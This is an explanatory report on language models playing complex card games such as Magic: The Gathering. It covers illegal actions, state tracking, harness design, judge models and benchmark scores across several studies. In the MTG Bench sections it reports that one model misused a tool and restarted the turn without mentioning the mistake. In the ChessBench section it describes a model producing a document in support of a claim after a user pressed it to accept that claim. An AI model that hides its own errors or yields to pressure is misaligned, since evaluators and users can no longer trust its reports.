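# Language models in complex card games: rule errors, board-state tracking and the reliability of judge models

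## What does a complex card game ask of a player?

Magic: The Gathering is a trading card game from Wizards of the Coast. Usually, two players each bring a deck they have built, draw cards from it and spend a resource called mana to play them. The aim is most often to reduce the opponent's life total from 20 to 0. Players build their decks from a pool that already held more than 20,000 different cards when Churchill, Biderman and Herrick described the game in *Magic* (2019).

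Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain the rules of Magic, and people now test how well they play it. A model plays by reading a text description of the game and writing out an action. Its only record of the board is that text, unless a tool stores another. In these tests, models have taken illegal actions, lost track of cards and played badly. How often this happens depends a great deal on the model and on how much of the work other software does for it.

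### The state of a game

The *game state* is everything true of the game at one moment: where each card is, both life totals, the mana available, whose turn it is and which effects have yet to happen. In Magic, the places a card can be are called *zones*. The main ones are the library (the deck), the hand, the battlefield (the table), the graveyard (the discard pile), exile (a pile for cards set aside, often for good) and the stack, where spells wait before they take effect. *State tracking* means keeping an accurate record of the game state as actions change it.

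Part of the state is hidden. Players see their own hands but not the opponent's, and normally nobody knows the order of either deck. The state also includes past events that the cards on the table don't show. For example, the creature Stalactite Stalker grows at the end of a turn if a permanent card (one that stays on the table once played, such as a creature or a land) went to its controller's graveyard at any point in that turn. The creature grows even if the card has since left the graveyard, according to the official release notes compiled by Dunks and Levine (2023). Players therefore can't rely on the current table alone to tell whether it will grow.

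A player must also keep track of timing. Each turn follows a fixed order of steps, and players can cast most cards only during some of them. When a player casts a spell, it goes onto the stack and the opponent gets a chance to respond. The last spell added takes effect first. Once a spell begins to take effect, players cannot respond until it finishes.

Card texts also override the general rules. Players normally draw a card every turn, but the text of the card Recycle includes "Skip your draw step". The card Artificial Evolution replaces words in another card's text. A *legal action* is therefore one that both the rules and the card texts allow in the current game state, so a player who knows the whole rulebook can still misjudge whether an action is legal.

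### One card, step by step

Walk with the Ancestors costs five mana, including one green. Its caster may return a permanent card from their graveyard to their hand, and then "discovers 4". This means they exile cards from the top of their deck, one at a time, until they exile a nonland card with a mana value (the total of its printed cost) of 4 or less. They may cast that card for free or put it into their hand. They then put the other exiled cards on the bottom of the deck in random order.

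Suppose the top four cards of a 40-card deck are a land, a creature with mana value 6, another land and Galvanic Giant. Galvanic Giant is a creature with mana value 4, and the same card has a second spell, Storm Reading, with mana value 7.

| Step | What changes in the game state | Where a player can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Casting | Five lands become tapped (used for the turn). Walk with the Ancestors moves from hand to stack. The player picks a target in the graveyard, or none. | Casting it on the opponent's turn; having no green mana; picking a card that is not a permanent card |
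| Response | The opponent may act. If the opponent removes the chosen target, the whole spell fails and goes to the graveyard. | Discovering anyway |
| Return | The target moves from graveyard to hand. | Listing the card in both zones |
| Exile | Four cards move face up from deck to exile. The deck falls to 36. | Stopping at a land or at the six-mana creature; going on past the Giant; treating the exile as optional |
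| Choice | The Giant moves to the stack or to the hand. | Paying mana for it; casting Storm Reading, whose mana value is above 4 |
| Clean-up | Three cards move from exile to the bottom of the deck, which rises to 39. Walk with the Ancestors moves to the graveyard. | Leaving the three cards in exile; keeping them in their old order; shuffling the whole deck |
| Arrival | If the player cast the Giant and the opponent does not stop it, it moves from stack to battlefield. | Attacking with it in the same turn |

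If the player returns a card and casts the Giant, cards change zones twelve times in all. Apart from bookkeeping, the player only decides whether to cast the spell, which card to bring back and whether to cast the Giant.

Small changes in the cards can change which plays are legal. Wizards of the Coast's *The Lost Caverns of Ixalan Mechanics* gives the example of Picnic Ruiner, a card with a creature half of mana value 2 and a spell half of mana value 4. A player who discovers 3 must stop at this card because the creature's mana value is low enough, but may not cast the spell half. With discover 4, the player could cast either half.

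Models do make mistakes at these points. MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026), a test published in June, includes among its example failures a turn in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used discover, never put the exiled cards back into the deck, and then reported its own mistake. The page also links to a turn in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly handled discover and two other effects that manipulate the deck.

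### What the Turing-completeness proof shows

Magic has a reputation as one of the most complex games people play, partly because Churchill, Biderman and Herrick proved that a Turing machine can be built from its cards. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. In their construction, creatures form the tape. A creature's type represents a symbol, and its size represents its distance from the point the machine is reading. The table of rules consists of 36 creatures with edited text, each of which produces a new creature when one of a certain type dies. Other cards force every move, so neither player has any decisions to make. The first player wins if the computation halts, and the game is a draw if it never does.

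No general method can determine whether any given program will halt, so none can determine the winner of every game of Magic, even when all remaining moves are forced. In *Magic* (2020), Biderman extended the argument to games in which the players still have choices, and proved that deciding whether a winning strategy exists is even harder than the halting problem.

The theorem does not explain the three cards left in exile. It concerns the eventual outcome of a chain of events with no limit on its length, on a board built for the purpose. Each step in the chain is easy to work out, since one creature dies and another appears. Churchill and colleagues conjecture that a computer can always work out the next game state from the current one and a legal move, provided players write any numbers they choose in binary. The theorem also applies to people and conventional software as much as to language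 models, and both can handle ordinary turns.

*The complexity of deciding legality of a single step of magic* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2016) is closer to the everyday problem. It proves that checking whether a single move is legal is coNP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as the cases grow. But it also proves that a fast method exists if the game leaves out either of two small sets of cards. The difficulty comes from combining particular cards, and discover does not require such a combination. The 2019 paper left open whether any algorithm can check legality in every possible position, though its authors suspected that none can.

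### Four kinds of error

An *illegal action* is one that the rules or the card texts forbid, such as casting Storm Reading for free in the example above. A player at a physical table can still put down the wrong card, and Biderman points out that Magic has rules for how to continue after an illegal move. Human judges at tournaments can disqualify players who break the rules on purpose.

In a *wrong state update*, the action was legal but the player records its effects incorrectly. The cards left in exile belong here.

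A *misread card* is an error about what a card's text means. Magic: The Gathering Wiki's *Discover* gives the wording of Geological Appraiser, a creature whose player discovers 3 when it enters the battlefield "if you cast it". A player who misses those four words will wrongly discover 3 when another effect puts the creature there without anyone casting it.

The last kind is the *legal but poor choice*. Some cards have an X in their cost, which lets the caster pay more mana for a larger effect. A player who discovers such a card and casts it for free must set X to 0, so a spell that deals X damage deals none. The rules allow this, but putting the card into their hand and paying for it on a later turn is nearly always better.

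These categories overlap because a misreading is a cause and an illegal action is an observable result. A player who overlooks the condition on Geological Appraiser takes an illegal action. A player who wrongly believes that discover obliges them to cast the card makes the same sort of mistake, but the resulting choice is legal, though poor. An error can also have effects on later turns. If a model records four untapped lands when there are three, it may next try to cast a spell it lacks the mana for, and the log will show an illegal action caused by a mistake made a turn earlier.

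### Three test set-ups

The software around the model affects which of these errors a test can detect. A *rules engine* is ordinary software that stores the game state, determines which actions are legal and carries out their effects. The *harness* is the program that gives the model the game state and tools, and relays its actions.

MTG Bench has no rules engine, so nothing blocks an illegal action. The model gets tools for simple deck operations, such as drawing the top card, putting a card on the bottom and shuffling, and has to manage everything else itself. To carry out the "discover" mechanic, for example, it must combine these operations in the right order. GPT-5.5 checks the turns for legality and scores them, which makes it a *judge model*, a language model that decides whether another model's play was legal or good. In one of the listed failures, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 misused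 a tool and then tried to restart the turn without mentioning the mistake, which the evaluation detected only later.

Other harnesses let the model propose any move, and a game engine checks each proposal and rejects the illegal ones. Depending on the design, the harness then lets the model try again, makes a default move or ends the turn. It can also count the rejections. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), which tests inexpensive models on a new strategy game called hexfolk, includes a referee that counts every invalid or late move.

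An engine can go further and offer the model only legal actions. mage-bench's *About the Project* describes a harness that does this, built on XMage, a program that implements the rules of Magic. The model receives the actual game state and picks one of the legal actions, and XMage works out the consequences. Human players get the same help in MTG Arena, the official computer version of the game. According to Wizards of the Coast's *MTG Arena Release Notes*, when a player uses the discover mechanic, the program displays the exiled cards and highlights the one that ended the search, and the player only has to choose whether to cast it or put it into their hand.

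### Why the scores do not compare

Without an engine, a player who casts Walk with the Ancestors and then the Giant must get all twelve card movements right. A player who gets each movement right 99% of the time will get the whole sequence right only about 89% of the time, if the errors are independent. With an engine that lists the legal actions, the same player makes the same few decisions but cannot get the movements wrong. A gap between two models' published scores may therefore come entirely from a difference in harness.

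The *illegal-action rate*, the share of a player's attempted actions that the rules forbid, has a similar problem. It is always zero when the model can pick only from a list of legal actions. When an engine refuses illegal proposals and allows another try, the rate depends on whether the tester counts the refused proposals. A model that completes 100 legal moves and has 20 proposals refused along the way has a rate of about 17% if they count and zero if they don't.

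The scores also measure different things, and no formula converts one kind into the other. MTG Bench reports a judge model's marks for individual turns. mage-bench calculates Elo ratings from wins and losses, so a model's rating depends on which other models it has faced. mage-bench also searches finished games for blunders (legal but poor choices), though its maker calls that analysis "pretty unreliable".

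MTG Auto Deck defends leaving the engine out on the grounds that a model clever enough to play Magic well should also be clever enough to do without one, and that an engine would improve the worst results but not the overall quality of play. This may be right for the strongest models, but it treats bookkeeping and judgement as a single ability, and a model can have one without the other. *Legal Is Not Good* found that an agent restricted to legal moves can still play worse than chance, so a perfect record of legal moves doesn't rule out very bad play. The study used cheap agents because its budget ruled out frontier models, so its finding is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

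## How often do models break the rules when no software stops them?

The most direct evidence on Magic comes from MTG Bench, the test without a rules engine that the developer Callum Ferguson released for MTG Auto Deck in June 2026. It covers 12 models, three of them at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Score | Cost per attempted turn |
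|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 95.4 | $0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | medium | 90.3 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | medium | 88.6 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | medium | 85.7 | $0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5 | low | 85.0 | $0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | low | 84.5 | $0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | medium | 79.6 | $0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | medium | 68.2 | $0.01 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | medium | 60.9 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | medium | 60.1 | $0.03 |
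| Grok 4.3 | medium | 59.7 | $0.02 |
| Kimi K2.6 | medium | 43.0 | $0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | medium | 39.8 | $0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | low | 26.6 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 12.8 | $0.01 |

The three models tested at both low and medium effort all scored higher at medium, by 5 to 13 points. But DeepSeek V4 Pro came last at high effort, so extra reasoning did not make up for the differences between models. Price was also a poor guide to a model's score. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 19 times as much per turn as GPT-5.4 nano at medium effort and scored 28 points lower.

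### What an MTG Bench score counts

The article that presents the scores omits the scoring formula, the number of turns each model played, and whether there was an opponent. The turn seems to be the unit of scoring, since costs are given per attempted turn. GPT-5.5 at medium effort graded the turns, including its own. A score of 95.4 could mean that 95.4% of turns were legal, or it could be an average grade that gives credit for partly correct turns or for good play. Without the formula, the scores can't be converted into illegal-action rates.

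Small gaps between models are hard to interpret without the number of turns. GPT-5.4 nano scored eight points higher than the larger GPT-5.4 mini, which could be a real difference or luck in a small sample. The gap of more than 80 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is much less likely to be due to chance.

Much of Magic's difficulty comes from having an opponent. If each model played alone, the test left out blocking, responses to spells and every card that affects the other player's side of the table, so the same models would have more chances to make mistakes in a full game.

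MTG Auto Deck links to three example failures. GPT-5.5 left exiled cards out of the deck in the low-effort run, so this failure does not count against the score of 95.4. Claude Opus 4.8, also at low effort, wrongly put a card back into the deck and then reported the mistake. Claude Fable 5, at medium effort, misused a tool and restarted without announcing it. The Opus and Fable failures both came on turn 1, before much of a board could have built up.

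All three failures involve the deck, but this may be because deck errors are easier to detect rather than more common. The tools record what happens to the deck, whereas the battlefield and life totals exist only in the model's own text. A checker has less to compare those with, so errors there may be easier to miss.

### Ludo, a much simpler game

In Ludo, players roll a die and race four pieces each around a board to a finish. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) gave six models hand-built positions, the rules and a die roll, and asked which piece to move. They withheld the list of legal moves and used a program to check every answer. The illegal-action rates below cover 440 positions per model.

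| Model | Illegal-action rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% |

The rate of illegal moves varied widely between kinds of position. Almost all of Qwen-Plus's illegal moves came in positions where the roll would carry a piece past the finish, which the rules forbid. It moved illegally in 43% of those positions and only once in the other 400. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the six models, made no illegal moves in the three kinds of position where a roll of six allowed it either to bring out a new piece or to move an existing one, but few answers can be illegal in those positions. In the other eight kinds, its rate of illegal moves was between 28% and 68%.

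Ludo is easier than Magic in two ways that affect these numbers. A player has at most four pieces to choose from, so even a guess is often legal. The model also received each position complete and up to date, so it didn't have to track the board and couldn't build on an earlier mistake. Under those conditions, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, almost never broke the rules. Jain and Kumar tested only models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their rates don't show what the best current models can do.

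### Without a list of legal moves

Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) built LudoBench, a test unrelated to the game Ludo, from pictures of five tabletop games, including the card game Res Arcana. In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, they argue that much of models' progress at games depends on software that tracks the state of the game and rejects illegal actions. Without it, they write, even strong models propose invalid moves in a game as well studied as chess.

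*ChessArena* (2025) measured this directly in chess by testing some models both with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt. GPT-4.1, playing in a fast mode, made illegal moves 1.6% of the time with the list and 18.4% without it. For ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, in a mode that allows longer reasoning, the figures were 0.3% and 8.7%. Models given the list still made some illegal moves because they wrote each move as text and could write one that was not listed.

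Models break the rules more often in unfamiliar positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-5 with moderate reasoning proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of positions unlike those of ordinary games, despite using about five times as much reasoning as in familiar ones. The study had no human players for comparison, but its authors argue that legality is still a fair test because the rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should slow down in unfamiliar positions without becoming less accurate.

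Models can also have low error rates in unfamiliar games. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had 12 models play newly generated games with cards, chips and auctions. An engine ran each game and played a random legal move whenever it could not find a legal one in a model's answer. This never happened with seven of the models, and it happened on 0.33% of moves with the worst of the other five. The engine also tracked the game state, so the models only had to choose moves. By contrast, two small models in *Legal Is Not Good* gave malformed or illegal answers about 98% of the time when they could write freely. The researchers had predicted 10–50%.

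LudoBench's 638 questions test whether a model can read a scene, apply the rules to it and find the best short sequence of actions. The benchmark does not count illegal actions. Nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, averaged 63%, 36% and 8% on these three levels, while hobbyist players who could consult the rulebook got 97%, 89% and 82%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because their averages include runs without a rulebook. The models also saw the game as an image, so some of their errors on the harder levels probably came from misreading it. A model that plays Magic from a text description does not face that problem.

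### Format errors and rule errors

A published rate can also mix rule-breaking with other failures. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena for strategic and social games, defines an invalid action as any response that breaks a rule, uses the wrong format or contains no action. The last two may only show that the model did not follow the instructions for writing its answer.

A model's error rate can depend heavily on whether unreadable answers count as errors. In one set of *ChessArena* games, the parser could not read 51.1% of the answers from OpenAI's o3, and another 1.6% were readable but illegal. The error rate is 53% if both count. If only illegal moves count, it is 1.6% of all answers, or about 3% of those the parser could read. BalatroBench, which tests models on the card game Balatro, avoids this problem by reporting unusable responses separately from well-formed actions that the game cannot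 carry out in its current state.

The penalty for an error can affect the measured error rate as well. In one of the *MINDGAMES* environments, a player who makes two invalid actions in a row loses the game, while another environment replaces each invalid action with a default move. After a forfeit, no further moves are counted, and a model that has just made two errors might well have made more.

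### Other card games

Measurements on card games other than Magic are scarce, and some of the evidence is anecdotal. Tang, Fang and Shah describe a single game of UNO against GPT-4o in *Trustworthy Game Agents*, a 2025 blog post. UNO players try to empty their hands by matching the colour or number of the last card played. The human player had reduced the deck to 56 cards, with only one Draw Two in each colour. GPT-4o played a red Draw Two after the human had used the only one, even though the latest messages listed that card in the discard pile. When the human objected, the model agreed that the move was illegal.

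The error is hard to interpret because nobody told GPT-4o which cards it held, so it had to invent its hand as it went along. The human also made a mistake, taking another turn after playing a Skip but not after a Reverse, which was supposed to work the same way.

Models lose track of cards that have left the hand in other games too. *Rule Synergy Analysis using LLMs* (2025), a study of how well models judge the combined effect of two cards, found that models commonly treated a played card as if it were still in the player's hand. The researchers added definitions of some rules to the prompt, but rule errors remained common. The models were analysing hypothetical situations, so the study did not measure how often they take illegal actions in play.

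### Newer models on a card game

The best recent figures come from Hearthstone Battlegrounds, a video game in which eight players buy creatures called minions, arrange them and watch them fight automatically. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) includes ten kinds of task that test whether a model can carry out the rules. These include identifying legal actions, calculating how much gold a player has left, and working out each minion's attack and health after a spell. Each model answered 80 of these tasks without tools, and the prompt contained the rule text of every card shown.

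GPT-6 Astra got 95% right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash got 90%. Other models from the same period did far worse. GPT-6.1 Sol got 56% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 29%. Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 is about two tasks, which is too little to rank them. Models ran with little or no reasoning, and any answer over a length limit counted as wrong, so the leading models might do better if allowed more reasoning and longer answers.

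Most of these errors are probably wrong state updates rather than illegal actions, because most of the tasks ask for the result of a legal action. Illegal actions did occur in a separate test, in which five models could try moves in a simulator before answering. Ma and Wang list illegal or wrongly numbered actions among the remaining causes of error, and note that the cards in a hand change position after each play.

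### From one action to a whole game

Even when a model rarely takes an illegal action, most of its games can contain at least one. If the rate is *p* per action and errors are independent, the share of games with no illegal action in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1%, about 37% of 100-action games would have no illegal action (0.99^100). A Battlegrounds player takes about 450 actions in a game, which would lower that share to about 1%.

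| Illegal-action rate | Clean games of 100 actions | Clean games of 450 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 10% |
| 1% | 37% | 1% |
| 4% | 2% | almost none |

Real errors cluster around particular rules, as Qwen-Plus's did in Ludo, so they are not independent. Suppose half of all games contain a card that raises the error rate to 2%, and the other half have no errors. The average is still 1%, but 57% of 100-action games now have no illegal actions. A mistake in the model's record of the board can have a similar effect, because it can cause several illegal actions in the same game and so concentrate them in fewer games.

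*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) reports, from a reading of game transcripts, that models also make more errors as a game goes on. The estimate that 37% of games are clean barely changes if the 1% error rate is an average over complete games, but it could be much too high if the rate comes from early moves only. If the rate climbed steadily from zero to 2% over 100 actions, a test of the first 50 would find an average rate of 0.5%, which would imply that 61% of games are clean. The true share would still be 37%. Tests on isolated positions, such as those in Ludo and Battlegrounds, may underestimate errors for the same reason.

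Small tests cannot measure low error rates precisely. DeepSeek-Chat made one illegal move in 440 Ludo positions. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% could easily produce that result, and one with a true rate of 1% would make no more than one error about 7% of the time. In games of 100 actions, a model with the lower rate would complete about 90% without an illegal move, compared with about 37% at the higher rate.

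The claim of "frequent errors" is plausible for the strongest models if errors are counted per game, but doubtful if they are counted per action. If MTG Auto Deck's score were the percentage of legal turns, GPT-5.5 at medium effort would get through ten turns without an illegal action about 62% of the time. The Battlegrounds results suggest that the leading models of autumn 2026 get most rules questions right even with little reasoning, while cheaper models released around the same time still fail often.

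Neither the June Magic scores nor the Battlegrounds tasks measure how often GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 break the rules over a full card game that they have to keep track of themselves. The Magic scores predate both models, and the Battlegrounds tasks are single questions with the state supplied. The two tests also give no rate of rule errors for people, so there is no human standard for what counts as frequent.

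## How accurately can a model apply written rules and update the board?

A player without a rules engine has to work out which actions are legal and then record what the chosen action changes. MTG Bench scores these two skills together. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) measures them separately. Four models received the complete rules of 35 games, and an exact simulator checked every answer. The games are mostly board games, puzzles and simple video games, including chess, several kinds of checkers, a version of Pac-Man and a Rubik's cube. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 or 2025.

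### Games written as logic

The rules are written in Game Description Language, a formal language for programs that must play unfamiliar games. A game state is a list of facts. For example, (location pacman 5 3) means Pac-Man is at coordinates (5, 3). Rules derive new facts from existing ones. For instance, one rule makes a square blank when a player moves a piece off it.

A fact remains true after a move only if some rule carries it over to the next state. The model therefore has to write out the whole state after a move, including everything that stayed the same. In Magic, this would mean listing the zone of every card after every action. The prompts contained the rules in their original code, without a plain-English version or worked examples, and asked for only the answer.

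### Four tasks and two measures

In the first task, the model receives the current state and a move, and writes the next state. In the second, it receives a state and lists every legal action. In the third, it receives only the rules and a sequence of moves from the start of the game, and writes the final state. In the fourth, the model also chooses the moves, which must be legal but don't have to be good.

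Świechowski and colleagues score the answers in two ways. The Jaccard index measures how far two lists overlap. If *Y* is the correct set of facts and *Y′* is the model's set, the index is

*J*(*Y*, *Y′*) = |*Y* ∩ *Y′*| / |*Y* ∪ *Y′*|

The index is the number of facts that appear in both sets, divided by the number that appear in at least one. It equals 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The *exact-match rate* is the share of answers with an index of 1. Answers that the checking program cannot read score zero on both measures. In tasks where the model generates actions, answers with illegal actions also score zero on both.

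A predicted board can have a high Jaccard index and still be wrong. Suppose a Magic game state consists of 100 facts, and a player who has cast Walk with the Ancestors leaves three cards in exile that belong in the deck. The player's list then has 97 correct facts and three wrong ones, so the index is 97/103, or 0.94, even though the deck is three cards short. A model that simply copied the old board would also score well on a large board, because most facts stay the same from one move to the next. In one version of the video game Snake, Llama 3.3 averaged 0.94 on the next-state task but got no state completely right.

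| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jaccard index | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact match | Gemini 2.5 Flash, exact match | GPT-OSS 120B, exact match | Llama 3.3 70B, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0.995 | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| All legal actions | 0.963 | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| State after five given moves | 0.865 | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five moves of its own, and the state | 0.808 | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

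Given the current board, Gemini 2.5 Pro updated the state correctly at least 85% of the time in 34 of the 35 games. Listing the legal actions was harder, particularly in games with many of them. In chess, only 15% of its lists were exactly right. This figure doesn't show how often it would play an illegal move, because a list with one omission counts as wrong and a player needs only one legal move. But a player who overlooks legal actions may miss the best one.

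The model scored lower on average when it chose its own moves than when it was given them. In chess, its exact-match rate fell from 65% to 10%, but in ordinary checkers it rose from 65% to 85%, perhaps because the model could choose moves with simple consequences.

### Do small errors compound?

Accuracy fell from 95.6% after one move to 73.4% after five, and Świechowski and colleagues' results for other numbers of moves point to a cause other than accumulating errors. Independent errors at the one-move rate would leave all five moves correct about 80% of the time (0.956^5). The measured rate is lower, which on its own might suggest that each error makes the next one more likely.

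| Moves from the start | Measured exact match | Predicted from the average rate | Predicted game by game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 87% | 88% |
| 5 | 73% | 80% | 83% |
| 7 | 70% | 73% | 79% |
| 10 | 70% | 64% | 75% |

The last column applies the formula to each game separately and then averages the results. This prediction is fairer because a single average hides differences between games. Suppose a model gets every move right in one game and 80% of moves right in another. Its average accuracy is 90%, so the formula predicts that it will get all five moves right 59% of the time (0.9^5). But it will get all five right 100% of the time in the first game and 33% of the time in the second, which averages to 66%.

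Gemini 2.5 Pro falls 8 to 10 points short of the game-by-game prediction at one, three, five and seven moves, and 4 points short at ten. The gap is there after the first move and stays about the same size through the seventh. If errors caused further errors, the gap would grow with the number of moves.

The gap must therefore come mostly from differences between the tasks. The prompt in the next-state task contains the current board, whereas in the multi-move task the model first has to derive the starting position from the rules. It also gives only the final state in its answer, so it can record the intermediate boards only in any reasoning it does beforehand.

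Three games account for much of the gap. In two small versions of checkers, the starting position includes facts about the white squares that no rule carries over, so they should disappear after the first move, but the models tended to keep them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every next state right in these two games when the prompt supplied the board, and none right when it had to derive the starting position and make one move. In the third game, battlebrushes, Gemini repeatedly misplaced brackets, which made its answers unreadable even when it had found all the facts. Its exact-match rate there was 5% after two moves and 90% after ten, so the errors had little to do with losing track of the board.

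Without these three games, the measured rate after five moves is 79% and the game-by-game prediction is 82%. After ten moves, the two are within a point. Leaving out games after seeing their scores makes the model look better than it is. The predictions are also uncertain, because the scores come in steps of 5%, which suggests 20 test cases per game, too few to distinguish a model that is always right from one that is right 97% of the time. Even so, independent errors plus a few specific misunderstandings explain the results fairly well.

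### Typical mistakes

Some mistakes came from the models following common sense instead of the written rules. The rules of a trading game called farmers don't say that a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind they hold, though a reader would expect them to. The models often applied this missing rule anyway, which made their game states wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when the researchers asked it directly whether the rules contained mistakes, but it applied the missing rule without comment when the task was to follow the rules as written. In this game it got 95% of single moves right and 30% of five-move sequences.

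Models also proposed illegal moves. Pieces in battlebrushes can move in only four directions, but the models tended to suggest diagonal moves. The movement rule refers to "adjacent" squares, and separate rules define that term, so a reader who assumes its everyday meaning can misapply the rule.

These mistakes have close counterparts in Magic. A model that corrects a rule in farmers because the rule looks incomplete could make a similar error with a card that leaves out a usual restriction. However, the study did not test card texts, and farmers is only one game.

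### Rule depth and unfamiliar labels

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in games with longer chains of rules that depend on one another. The study calls the length of such a chain the rule depth. The correlation between a game's maximum depth and the model's exact-match rate, averaged over the four tasks, was −0.53, so depth accounts for about 28% of the variation in that rate between games. Gemini 2.5 Flash's exact-match rate correlated most strongly with the number of rules used to work out the next state (−0.60).

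These correlations are only suggestive. The researchers looked at 40 properties across 35 games, five of which are kinds of checkers, so some strong correlations could arise by chance. Games with deep rules may also tend to have many rules, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

A renaming experiment gives firmer evidence because it changed only the names in the rules, such as "cell" and "opponent", and kept the logic the same. One version used random strings of letters and numbers, another used numbered labels such as "term12", and a third used ordinary words with no connection to the game, so that "cell" became "openvessel". The table shows exact-match rates after five given moves.

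| Names in the rules | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Random strings | 64% | 41% | 8% | 6% |
| Numbered labels | 58% | 43% | 8% | 1% |
| Unrelated words | 52% | 31% | 1% | under 1% |

Every model's exact-match rate fell most with unrelated words. Świechowski and colleagues infer that misleading names reduce accuracy more than meaningless ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop with random strings was small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.11), but its drop with unrelated words was not (*p* = 0.0005). The researchers call the overall effect mild, which is reasonable for the strongest model but not for GPT-OSS 120B, whose rate fell from 39% to 1%.

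The result also depends on the choice of measure. When random strings replaced the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro's Jaccard index rose from 0.865 to 0.898 even though its exact-match rate fell. It failed completely less often but made small errors more often.

Magic also gives ordinary words special meanings, such as "library" for a deck. The established terms appear many times in models' training data, so misleading names are more likely to cause errors with newly printed cards and mechanics.

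### Coherence in chess

*ChessBench* (2026), a document on a York University website, makes the much stronger claim that leading models cannot maintain an adequate internal model of a chessboard. Its byline is "Claude.ai", and it is not a conventional university study. The blogger who posted it, jonathan (2026), explains in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote it after a long argument in which jonathan pressed the model to accept the claim. The scores come from a separate benchmark of the same name, which the post connects with the machine learning engineer Benjamin Brumfield.

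The document's main measure is *coherence*, the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games with no illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.915, followed by GPT-5.5 (0.890), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.810), Claude Fable 5 (0.764) and o3 (0.716). Since the share of legal moves cannot exceed 1, at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move. If it made about 40 moves per game, roughly 0.2% of its moves were illegal.

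The document names Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the best model and then applies the 8.5% limit to "the best model", although the limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is 19%. The document also puts human coherence at about 1.0 without citing any data.

The document's main evidence is that giving "Claude Opus" a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. The document does not specify the version of Opus or describe the test. Even if the figures are correct, a list of legal moves removes the need to apply the rules but does not show the model where the pieces are. The improvement is equally consistent with a model that sees the board correctly but misapplies the rules. The document acknowledges this at one point, but its conclusion still treats the result as confirmation that the model loses track of the board.

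Coherence measures whether moves are legal, which is only indirect evidence of board tracking, because a player can make a legal move while misremembering where several other pieces are. *ChessArena* tested board tracking directly by asking models to reconstruct the position in blindfold play. DeepSeek-R1 got 5% of the boards right and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking got 1%. Both models date from 2025.

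Models also made more illegal moves on crowded boards in *ChessArena*. About 5.5% of answers were illegal when the board held more than 24 pieces, compared with 1.6% when it held 12 or fewer. Unlike a chessboard, the table in Magic often fills up as the game goes on. If the same pattern holds there, models would make more illegal moves later in the game.

### Tracking cards in Hanabi

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of state tracking in a card game. It studies Hanabi, in which two to five players cooperate to build five coloured stacks of cards in order, for a maximum score of 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own and depend on clues from the others. They must remember what each clue revealed and which card it referred to, even after cards have moved.

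In one set-up, a rules engine gave the model each player's knowledge and the colours and numbers each card could still be. In the other, the model had to work this out for itself and write notes, which it received back on its next turn. Each model played 40 games in each set-up, with copies of itself as teammates. When keeping its own notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, Grok-3-mini 2.1 points lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each about 3.7 points lower.

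The models chose from a list of legal moves in both set-ups, so mistakes in their notes led to weaker play rather than illegal moves. The lost points are an imperfect measure of tracking, because the models also had more to write each turn when they kept notes, and the engine's deductions may not have helped much anyway. In an earlier trial with a different prompt, Grok-3-mini's average score rose slightly, from 14.5 to 15.4, when those deductions were removed. That trial repeated one deal ten times, so the increase may be due to chance.

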